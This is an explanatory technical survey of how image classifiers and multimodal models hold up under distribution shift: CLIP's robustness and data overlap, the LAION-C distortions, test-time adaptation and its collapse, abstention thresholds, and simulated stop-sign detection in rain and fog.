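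Robustness to synthetic changes was a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2. Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to pixel attacks. Adversarially trained networks did show effective robustness on one test, which takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames. Their accuracy was 6.7 points above the line on average, but it was still 8.5 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks, so the robustness was of little use.

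In at least one exception, DeepAugment combined with AugMix reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The weak correlations show that performance averaged over many corruptions is a poor proxy for performance on photographs from a new source. But none of the natural test sets focuses on bad weather, so training on simulated fog may still help in real fog.

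As of 2020, training on more data was the only change that improved robustness to several natural shifts, but the gains were uneven. A network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23 points. In the best case, extra data reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Shrinking the ImageNet training set by a factor of up to 32 lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, which suggests that the number of images matters less than their source.

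### CLIP and two explanations of its scores

The gains from data looked much larger after OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million pairs of web images and captions. Training moves the features of each image towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a stop sign" and choosing the closest phrase, so it needs no labelled examples of the task.

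One version of CLIP scores 63.38% on ImageNet and 42.32% on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings of the same classes. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet, with somewhat higher accuracy on ImageNet itself, would score about 14% on the drawings. In 2022, Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training data and found that the captions, the training objective and the number of images mattered little.

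It is unclear why training on large, varied image datasets makes networks more robust. Varied images may teach more general features, which also work on kinds of pictures absent from the training data. Or the training images, if they come from the web, may already include many drawings, so a test on drawings would not show how the network handles unfamiliar input. Only the first explanation gives a reason to expect robustness to a perturbation that is absent from the data.

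### Removing similar images, then a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second explanation on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. The explanation was plausible because about 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP network trained on LAION also correctly classified up to 69% of the drawings with near-duplicates there, compared with 35% of those with no close match.

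They combined about 200 million deduplicated LAION images with the ImageNet training set. For each test drawing, they used CLIP's image features to measure how similar its closest match in ImageNet was. Then they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing than that match. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no closer to the test drawings than ImageNet is.

A CLIP network trained from scratch on the remaining images scored 68.34% on ImageNet and 44.78% on the drawings. For a network with that ImageNet score, the line for ImageNet networks predicts roughly 14% on the drawings, so CLIP's effective robustness was about 31 points, compared with about 36 without the deletions. Close matches therefore accounted for only about five points, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP had learned more general features because of the scale and variety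 of its data.

But the procedure deletes a sketch of a dog only if it closely resembles one in the test, so sketches of other things and of dogs in other poses stay. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) re-examined a version of the data that they had cleaned against six test sets at once, and found that at least 6.4% of it, or more than ten million images, was still renditions.

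So they removed the style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained classifiers on most of them, and kept only images the classifiers sorted with an estimated precision of 98%. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. The table gives CLIP's average accuracy on the cleaned test sets after training on 57 million images of each kind.

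| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half. The filter's removal of ambiguous images doesn't explain the fall, because replacing some natural images with clear renditions restores the score without bringing the ambiguous images back (middle row). The ratio between the first and last rows stayed roughly constant for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more natural photographs alone probably wouldn't close the gap. The 17.81% may be slightly too high, since a precision of 98% allows up to about a million misplaced images in the "natural" set.

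The 2024 result overturns the 2023 paper's conclusion, though their measurements are compatible. CLIP needs training images of the same general kind as the test images, but not near-copies of them. Mintun and colleagues similarly found that, for corruptions, a small share of similar training images kept the error low.

General features do exist to some extent. Networks trained on more natural photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. On other natural photographs, including odd viewpoints and deliberately hard cases, the network trained without renditions was as robust as one trained on ordinary LAION data. Nobody has separated the two explanations for these photographs, because it is hard to say which training images count as "the same kind" as an odd viewpoint. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their finding to hold for other domains but tested only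 style. Testing it for fog would require removing the foggy photographs from a web collection and training again.

### LAION-C

The other way to test on something new is to invent it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar damage, since a search of LAION for the names of its corruptions readily turns up similar images. They designed six distortions that should hardly ever occur on the web:

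- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of them another photograph of similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws it as short, bent strokes.
- Glitched displaces strips of the image and its colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes and stickers cover the picture with figures or with patches of other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths, and the images fall into 16 everyday classes, so random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. As evidence that the distortions are new, Li and colleagues compared the distribution of image features in LAION with that in each benchmark. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. They also point out that networks perform worse on LAION-C, which is weaker evidence because a distortion can be hard without being new.

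Nineteen people classified distorted images in a laboratory, completing 11,400 trials in total. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and two seconds to answer. The table compares them with some of the models. EVA-G is a large image network with broad pretraining, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are multimodal models from 2024, which accept both images and text.

| Accuracy (%) | Average | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers |
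|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 19.9 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |
| Gemini | 50.2 | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |

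In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks performed close to chance on a type of noise they had not been trained on. Here the best network beats the best person by 12 points on distortions it was probably never trained on. This is the strongest evidence in this area that broad training gives some robustness to new perturbations.

But the lead comes entirely from the last three columns. On the first three distortions, EVA-G averages 57.7% and the best person 64.0%. The shapes and stickers hide about two thirds of the object at the weakest setting and more than 90% at the strongest, and Li and colleagues think the networks partly rely on the background that remains visible. The background helps when birds appear against sky. A network that inferred a covered stop sign from the surrounding junction would be right fairly often, but it might also detect stop signs at junctions that have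 none.

The distorted images still contain usable information, despite the low scores elsewhere. When Li and colleagues trained one large network on images with these exact distortions, its average score rose from about 57% to 88%. Broad pretraining alone had not taught the network to use much of that information.

### Vision and multimodal models in 2026

Broad training has raised scores on the older corruptions considerably. Li and colleagues list 40 networks with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Yang and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet gets 39.2%, or 46.5% with their best recipe.

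Current multimodal models also withstand most ordinary damage to images, with some surprising exceptions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open models from four families on multiple-choice questions about images. It altered the images in 133 ways, using 42 corruptions at three severities each and seven simple changes such as flips. The table gives results for five models on MMBench, a test in which most answers depend on the picture. The last three columns show the accuracy on clean images minus the drops reported in the paper.

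| Model | Clean images | Worst mild corruption | Worst of all 133 | No image at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 81.4% | 62.1% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 84.6% | 61.3% | 43.0% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 77.1% | 57.2% | 42.1% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 82.1% | 54.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 74.6% | 53.2% | 41.2% |

Plain accuracy makes such models look more robust than they are, as the last column shows. Molmo2-8B answers 40% of the questions correctly without seeing any image, so a fall to 54.5% means that the worst alteration removes 70% of the accuracy the model gains from seeing the image. The "worst of all 133" column gives accuracy when the single most harmful alteration is applied to every question, so worst-case accuracy in the stricter sense used earlier would probably be lower.

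How bad a corrupted image looks to a person poorly predicts how much the corruption lowers a model's score. Strong darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average over nine models, while mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Resampling and elastic stretching caused the largest drops. Turning the image upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest severity, but some of that drop may not reflect a weakness in the models, because the flip changes the correct answer to questions about what is above or below something.

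Larger models were not reliably more robust, and each family had its own weak points. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* summarises an earlier test of 84 CLIP models with a similar result, in which the design of the image network strongly affected sensitivity to blur. The 2026 test covered only open models with at most 30 billion parameters, so its figures may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

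Photographing images with real cameras causes more errors than most of these simulations. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 44 classifiers, including image-text models like CLIP, on ImageNet pictures that were displayed on a screen or printed, then photographed under many capture settings. A setting counts as mild if the models average at least 40% accuracy on it. Even in mild settings, models misclassified 16.7% of screen recaptures and 36.0% of print recaptures of images whose originals they had classified correctly. More than half of the print settings were "extreme", with average accuracy below 20%. These labels are based on model accuracy, so they don't show whether a person could still recognise the pictures.

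The same experiment qualifies the 2020 finding about synthetic tests. Wei and colleagues applied 18 synthetic corruptions to each picture and ranked the pictures by the model's average confidence in the correct label. The 20% with the lowest average confidence included 67% of the later failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under mild print recapture, compared with 58% and 36% when ranked by confidence on the clean picture, and 20% expected by chance. Synthetic corruptions can therefore help developers choose which images to test physically, even if a network's average score on them is a poor guide to its robustness elsewhere. Under extreme settings, however, the ranking was hardly better than chance.

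### When nobody outside can inspect the training data

Anyone can check whether a perturbation was absent from the training data of a model trained on ImageNet. For a model trained on LAION, this check requires hand labelling and a purpose-built classifier, and the result is subject to error. Outsiders cannot check GPT-4o or Gemini, because OpenAI and Google have not published the training images for these models.

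One substitute is to test a model on distortions invented after its training ended. These cannot themselves be in the training data, although similar ones may be. LAION-C met this standard for the models in its first test. Its images are now public, and a web crawl could collect them even though Li and colleagues asked that nobody train on them. Such a test therefore needs new distortions for each generation of models.

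Dates cannot be used to rule out fog or snow in a training set, because people have photographed both for as long as there have been cameras. A carmaker that builds on a general-purpose image network can assume that the training data included some foggy roads, but cannot know how many, how dense the fog was, or whether any of the images showed a particular country's signs. A good score on foggy test images is useful evidence about similar fog, but weak evidence about conditions that rarely appear on the web, such as a sign half-covered by wet snow and lit by the car's headlights. CLIP's scores on drawings also looked like general robustness, until researchers removed drawings from the training set and the scores fell. For a closed model, only the owner of the data can run that experiment.

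## Adapting or declining to answer while the system runs

Developers who don't know which conditions a network was trained on can still use the images it receives on the road. A car driving in fog, for example, takes thousands of unlabelled pictures whose statistics differ measurably from those of clear pictures. Test-time adaptation uses these images to adjust the network while it runs. The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and have the system decline to answer when it detects unreliable input.

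### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which bring each internal feature to a common scale. The layer subtracts the feature's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies a scale γ and an offset β learned in training:

output = γ · (value − μ) / σ + β.

In ordinary use, μ and σ keep the values they had on the training images. Suppose a feature has mean 10 and deviation 4 in clear weather, and fog halves every value and adds 11, which gives mean 16 and deviation 2. A value of 14 in clear air then becomes 18 in fog. With the clear-weather statistics, the layer turns 18 into (18 − 10)/4 = 2.0, twice what the same scene would have produced in clear air. With the fog statistics, it gives the correct value, (18 − 16)/2 = 1.0. This correction doesn't require a description of the fog in advance. Real fog affects distant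 objects more than near ones, so a single correction for the whole image can remove only part of its effect.

A few images give poor estimates of μ and σ. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore blend old and new statistics:

μ = (N · μ_train + n · μ_new) / (N + n),

and likewise for the variance σ². Here n is the number of new images and N is a weight that the developers choose. With N = 16 and eight foggy images, the mean in the example is 12 and the deviation about 3.5, so 18 becomes 1.7.

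On ImageNet-C, this lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 71.4% using a single image, to 65.0% using batches of eight, and to 62.2% using all the images with the same corruption and severity. The gain adds to that from augmentation: the error of a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix fell from 53.6% to 45.4%. But the gain disappeared for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. One network's error stayed at about 51.7%, and a larger network's rose slightly, from 45.7% to 47.3%. Such networks may have been trained on images varied enough that their training statistics already fit the corrupted ones.

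### TENT

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went a step further and also adjusted γ and β. Without labels they couldn't use the cross-entropy loss, so they used the entropy of the network's own predictions,

H = −Σ p(k) · ln p(k), summed over the labels k.

Entropy is low when the network is confident. With two labels, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give H = 0.67, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Wang and colleagues chose it because confident predictions are more often correct, and because entropy rose along with the loss as they made corruptions more severe. Their method, TENT, works as follows:

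1. Take a batch of unlabelled images, for example 64, and recompute μ and σ from it in every normalisation layer.
2. Output the predictions for this batch.
3. Compute how small changes to γ and β would change the average entropy of these predictions.
4. Change γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy, and go on to the next batch.

TENT keeps more than 99% of the network's weights fixed. In 2020, it reached an average error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone and 50.2% for the best robust training method in the comparison that used no extra images. But when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, TENT raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

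### How adaptation fails

The ImageNet-C tests were favourable to adaptation because each batch contained many classes and only one corruption at one severity, and the network started afresh for each combination. A car's camera instead takes dozens of pictures of the same few objects in a row.

Recomputing the statistics can then remove information the network uses to make its prediction. Suppose a feature has a value of about 18 on stop signs, and every image in the batch shows a stop sign. The batch mean is about 18, so the normalised value is about 0 for every image, and the later layers no longer receive the information that the feature was strong.

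Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, tested TENT on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The unadapted ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 18.0%. TENT lowered this to 0.1% (the level of random guessing) with batches of one image, 2.1% when the images arrived class by class, and 2.3% when all 15 corruptions were mixed.

The same thing happens on driving footage. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) used consecutive frames from a German driving dataset with computer-generated rain. The unadapted network misclassified 12.3% of the objects. Recomputing the statistics raised this to 35.4%, and TENT raised it to 39.6%. The paper's own method keeps a memory of 64 recent images, balanced across the predicted classes, and adapts on those. Its error was 10.9%, but the results varied by several points between runs, so this is weak evidence that it improves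 on the unadapted network.

The entropy objective adds a further problem because it doesn't include the correct label. If the network assigns "stop" a probability of 0.6 for a foggy yield sign, lowering the entropy raises that probability. The changed weights also make "stop" more likely for similar images, and the next update reinforces the error. Entropy reaches its minimum when the network becomes the constant classifier described earlier and returns "stop" with probability 1 for every image. Researchers call this outcome collapse, and many count a network as collapsed once its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted network.

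### Periodic resets

Early tests were too short to reveal how common collapse is. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark with 7.5 million images per run, equal to about 69 hours of video at 30 frames per second. Each image has two corruptions, one fading out as the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. The benchmark has three difficulty levels, set by how well an unadapted ResNet-50 performs.

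They also tried a very simple remedy, adapting as usual but restoring the original weights every 1,000 steps. The table gives average accuracy over whole runs. ETA is a variant of TENT that skips uncertain and repetitive images, and EATA also penalises moving far from the original weights.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
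| TENT | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| ETA with resets | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Recomputing the statistics avoided collapse here because it starts again with each batch, so errors cannot build up. Among the methods that update weights, only EATA avoided collapse without full resets, but it failed on a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. It scored 38.5% there at medium difficulty, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% with resets. Across nine network designs at two difficulties, the resets matched or beat EATA in most cases, though EATA was sometimes slightly ahead.

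Resets work because the network adapts faster than it collapses. ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images and then declined gradually. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, 12,500 images take about seven minutes, and the reset interval of 64,000 images is about 36 minutes. A car may therefore pass through a fog bank before its network has fully adapted to the fog.

One could also reset the network after every image. Niu and colleagues tested MEMO, which adapts the network to several altered copies of one image and then undoes the adaptation. It raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.0% to about 24%, whatever the order of the images. But on one graphics processor it took 1.1 seconds per image, about 500 times as long as TENT.

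### Adaptation in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have reduced collapse but not eliminated it. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a follow-up to the work by Niu and colleagues, still lists mixed conditions, small batches and unbalanced classes as cases where adaptation can be harmful.

The 2023 resets also remain hard to beat. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that its method, PeTTA, outperformed periodic resets at every interval tried, but the paper combined the resets with a different base method from the one Press and colleagues used. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran many methods in one code base on Press and colleagues' benchmark. PeTTA averaged 21.8% over the three difficulties, while ETA with periodic resets averaged 32.9%.

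Lim and colleagues reset the network only when it shows signs of collapse. They average the network's outputs over a batch and measure how concentrated this average is on a few labels. If the concentration rises above its recent average, they restore the original weights, starting with the layers nearest the output. They restore more layers when the excess is larger. The table shows the effect of adding different safeguards to ROID, a 2024 method that continually mixes the original weights into the current ones.

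| Added to ROID | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| Periodic resets (2023) | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ReservoirTTA (2025) | 50.9% | 40.9% | 13.7% |
| Triggered resets (2026) | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The periodic resets and the 2025 method have almost the same average. The triggered resets are clearly better on the hard level, although Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small part of that level's data. An accuracy of 22% is also too low to be useful for driving. With a vision transformer, periodic resets averaged 46.0% over the three levels and triggered resets averaged 47.7%.

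A car on a motorway may pass only speed-limit signs for a while, which also concentrates the predictions. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did little harm and could help, because they interrupt one-sided updates.

Another common safeguard is to train the running network, called the student, on the predictions of a second network, the teacher, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) found that this only delays collapse. At each step the teacher typically keeps 99.9% of its weights and takes 0.1% from the student. After 1,000 steps the original weights still make up 37% of the teacher, but after 5,000 steps they make up less than 1%, and by then the student is learning from its own accumulated errors.

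In one of their tests, the slow-moving teacher gave 35.5% accuracy on a single pass through the ImageNet-C corruptions, and a fixed teacher gave 35.4%. When they repeated the sequence 20 times, the slow-moving teacher's accuracy fell to 22.1% and the fixed teacher's rose to 36.9%. In another test, an even slower teacher beat the fixed one over 20 repetitions but fell far behind it over 100. A developer who runs only a short test could therefore choose a method that fails after longer use.

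All of these remedies tie the network to its original weights in some way. This limits the damage, but the running network still differs from the one the developers tested. Any accuracy they measured or certificate they computed beforehand applies to the original weights. Gong and colleagues point out that a system that learns from whatever inputs it receives also gives attackers a way to influence it.

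### Declining the least certain cases

Adaptation still produces an answer for every image. A selective classifier answers only when some score c(x), such as the network's confidence, is at least a threshold τ. Two numbers describe it:

coverage = share of images with c(x) ≥ τ

selective risk = error rate among those images.

Raising the threshold τ normally lowers both coverage and the error rate. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes the usual way to set τ, which is to fix a target coverage and estimate the matching threshold after training. Developers can also fix a tolerable error rate and accept the resulting coverage.

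Suppose, with invented figures, that a network reads 1,000 signs in clear weather and 1,000 in dense fog.

| Threshold | Clear: answered | Clear: errors among answers | Fog: answered | Fog: errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 4.0% | 100% | 37.0% |
| 0.70 | 97% | 2.6% | 80% | 31.3% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 1.1% | 55% | 25.5% |
| 0.99 | 70% | 0.3% | 30% | 20.0% |

A developer who tests in clear weather might choose a threshold of 0.90, because withholding a tenth of the answers cuts the errors from 40 to 10. In fog, the same threshold leaves 140 errors in 550 answers, whereas a calibrated network would make at most about 55. The fog columns assume roughly the accuracy and overconfidence that the results of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues imply for heavy simulated rain.

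Labelled foggy images would reveal the problem, but in this example no threshold in the table fixes it. Even at a threshold of 0.99, one answer in five is wrong. The network misclassifies many of the signs for which its confidence is highest, so changing the threshold cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones.

Statistical guarantees for thresholds have the same weakness. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes conformal risk control, which uses labelled calibration data to choose a setting that keeps the expected loss below a target. The guarantee holds if the calibration data and the later data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. It therefore does not cover a system calibrated on sunny images and then used on foggy roads.

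A confidence threshold becomes less reliable when combined with TENT, because TENT raises confidence whether or not the answers are right. Niu and colleagues note that a collapsed network has very low entropy, and they use this as a signal to reset it. A confidence threshold would accept nearly all of a collapsed network's answers. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a method for language model decisions that is designed to combine adaptation and abstention more safely, by keeping the selective risk below a target as conditions change and updating the model only if accuracy improves on the new conditions without falling on earlier ones. But the method needs labelled examples after each change, which a car driving into fog doesn't have.

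### Disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

Some scores measure how much the networks in an ensemble disagree. An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, for example from different random starting weights. If three of five networks return "stop" and two return "yield", the system can decline to answer, even if each network is confident.

Disagreement between networks reveals more errors when the networks make different mistakes. Suppose each of five networks misreads 20% of foggy signs. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on the same sign only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If all five misread the same signs in the same way, they agree on a wrong answer 20% of the time, and comparing their answers detects none of these errors. Networks trained on the same clear photographs probably fall between these two cases. Running five networks takes five times the computation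 of running one.

Lim and colleagues use a related measure that needs only two networks. They measure how often the adapted network and the original return different labels, and treat frequent disagreement as a sign that conditions are far from those in training. They use this measure to adjust the adaptation, but a system could also use it as a warning.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs instead checks whether the image resembles the training data. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) explains that such detectors compute a familiarity score and that many abstention methods apply a threshold to a score of this kind. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct labels do not, as with fog on a stop sign. The paper calls abstention under this kind of shift underexplored.

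One image may not be enough to detect a change in conditions, as the feature from the normalisation example shows. In clear weather, the feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, so a foggy image with a value of 16 is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which is common in clear weather too. The average over 25 independent clear images has a standard deviation of 4/√25 = 0.8, so an average of 16 is 7.5 standard deviations away and almost certainly means that conditions have changed. Neighbouring video frames are strongly correlated, so a car would need more than 25 frames.

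Schneider and colleagues tested a measure like this on ImageNet-C. The further a network's normalisation statistics on corrupted images were from its training statistics, the more errors it made. A straight line fitted to this relationship for one type of corruption predicted accuracy without labels to within one or two percentage points on that type. On other corruptions in the same category, such as another kind of blur, it was off by 5 to 15 points.

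A broadly trained network may classify unfamiliar images correctly, in which case a strict detector would decline unnecessarily. The network can also misclassify a familiar-looking image, since a sticker can change the predicted label without making the rest of the scene look unusual. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) credits the guarantee by Goldwasser and colleagues to the option to abstain, but even that guarantee lets a system decline every unfamiliar image.

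### A safe fallback and the time to use it

Declining to answer is useful only if something safe happens next. A program that sorts photographs can pass a doubtful one to a person and wait. A self-driving car is still moving when it declines to classify a sign, so it needs a safe way to proceed without an answer.

Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 50 metres to stop, plus 20 metres if the system takes a second to decide. If the system first finds that a sign is unreadable when the vehicle is 40 metres away, the vehicle cannot stop in time. At 50 km/h it could, since it would need about 38 metres, including the one-second delay.

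Handing over to a driver takes longer. If the driver needs five seconds to look up and take control, the car covers 100 metres before it starts to brake and stops after 150 metres in total. In the fog from the earlier example, a sign at 150 metres keeps only 5% of its contrast, so the system would have to start the handover before much of the sign was visible. Tesla's visibility warnings, discussed in a later section, also depend on a driver who can respond in time.

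The car therefore has to slow down in response to the fog, not to individual signs. This also helps when the network misses a sign entirely. No confidence threshold can catch that failure, because there is no prediction to decline, and the car would drive on as if the road were clear. Slowing early also reduces the number of emergency decisions. At a threshold of 0.90, the network declines 45% of the signs in the fog table, and braking hard for each of them would endanger the traffic behind.

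## Tests of stop-sign and road-scene recognition in bad weather and under tampering

Most of the experiments so far scored single images, but a car also needs the right answer early enough to act on it. A network that recognises a stop sign only from five metres away may score well on accuracy, but a car travelling at 30 mph would pass the sign before it could stop. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how far a car was from a stop sign when its detectors became confident that the sign was there. They did this work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mostly in simulation.

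### How far away the car has to recognise the sign

A car keeps rolling while its system reacts. At s kilometres per hour it moves s/3.6 metres every second, so a reaction time of r seconds uses up s·r/3.6 metres. The brakes then have to remove the car's kinetic energy, ½·m·v². The force available for this is at most f·m·g, where f is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². Force times distance equals the energy removed, so the mass cancels and the braking distance is v²/(2·f·g). With the speed in kilometres per hour, that is s²/(254·f). Vassilev and colleagues use the slightly rounder formula

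stopping distance = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f).

The table applies it to a car at 30 mph (48.29 km/h) with a reaction time of one second.

| Road | Friction f | Reaction | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.75 | 13.4 m | 12.4 m | 25.84 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.25 | 13.4 m | 37.3 m | 50.72 m |

The wet figure depends heavily on the friction value. The paper gives a range of 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt, which gives stopping distances of 29 to 107 m at this speed. The dry figure is optimistic because it assumes a friction coefficient of 0.75, or a deceleration of about 7.4 m/s². The paper treats this as a comfortable stop, but most passengers would call it an emergency stop. At the 4 m/s² used in the previous section's braking example, the car would need about 36 m to stop on a dry road.

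### Five detectors and one threshold

The CURE-TSR classifiers received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in the whole camera frame, draw a box around it, and give the box a label and a confidence score. Vassilev and colleagues compared five detectors: YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, which process a frame in a single pass; two sizes of DETR, which uses a transformer; and RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR. All five had been trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that is not specific to driving.

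At each distance, the researchers took each of the five detectors' confidence that the frame contained a stop sign, set values below 0.20 to zero, and computed the mean and standard deviation. They counted an approach as safe if the mean reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance and stayed above 0.75 as the car got closer. They used a stopping distance of 25.55 m at 30 mph, slightly less than the formula gives.

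This rule is demanding because a detector that misses the sign contributes a zero to the mean. If four detectors report 0.9 and the fifth reports nothing, the mean is 0.72, which is below the 0.75 threshold, and the approach fails. The other four would need to average 0.94 for it to pass. An approach can therefore fail even when some detectors saw the sign, and a car that used only the best of the five might have stopped in time. Vassilev and colleagues say that the 0.75 threshold suits this particular manoeuvre and is not a general safety standard.

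A large standard deviation is a warning sign because it means the detectors disagree. As with any ensemble, it doesn't reveal mistakes the detectors share. Such mistakes are likely here because all five detectors were trained on the same photographs and three belong to the same design family.

### Simulated approaches in rain and fog

The researchers ran the first set of tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They set cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's compass direction and height to three levels each, giving 3⁵ = 243 combinations of weather and light. They paired each combination with four scenes, for a total of 972 scenarios: an unobstructed sign, a sign with a little of it hidden by an ambulance, one with more of it hidden, and one with a fire engine parked behind it as a confusing background. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and added trees, bushes, poles,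 pedestrians and altered signs.

In clear weather with nothing in the way, mean confidence passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance. Over the whole first set, fog density and the sun's height had the largest effect of the five weather settings. The table shows some of the failures the paper describes in detail.

| Scene | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Passes 0.75 at |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance | about 0 | just under 13.55 m |
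| Night with heavy rain, ambulance | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Day with heavy rain, ambulance | about 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Night with cloud, some rain and some fog, ambulance | about 0 | 11 to 12 m |
| Dusk with extreme rain and fog, tree | about 0.70 | 19.55 m briefly, then about 8 m |

In the daytime rain, the detectors became confident 11 to 12 m from the sign. The car travels 13.4 m during a one-second reaction time, so it would pass the sign before it started braking. To stop within 12 m, it could go no faster than about 28 km/h on a dry road, or 20 km/h on a wet one with the friction value above.

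In these examples, what stood in front of the sign affected recognition more than the weather did. On a clear day, the ambulance already delayed recognition to under 13.55 m. Rain shortened the distance by about two metres more, but this figure is rough because most of the distances quoted in the paper are three metres apart. The weather in the tree scene was far worse than in any of the ambulance scenes, yet confidence at the stopping distance was 0.70 instead of nearly zero.

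It is also unclear whether the requirement should include cases like the ambulance. A parked vehicle can hide most of a sign from a distance and reveal it as the car draws level, so a person looking at the frame taken at 25 m might not find the sign either. As with the altered digits, the same frames would have to be shown to people to determine whether the detectors are at fault.

Vassilev and colleagues used the dry stopping distance of 25.55 m in every simulated approach, including those in rain. The failures in the table still stand, since they would be worse on a wet road, but some of the successes are doubtful. An approach in heavy rain that passed 0.75 at 30 m would count as safe, though by the paper's formula the car would need another 20 m. The farthest simulated reading quoted in the paper is at 43.55 m, which is already too close to stop from 30 mph on the wet road.

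Confidence also went up and down during some approaches. On the rainy night it rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 m and then recovered. A car that decides whether to brake from each frame alone might release the brakes during such a dip. Storing the detection once confidence passes the threshold would solve this, but false detections would be stored too. It wouldn't help in the ambulance scenes, where no detection passed the threshold before the stopping distance.

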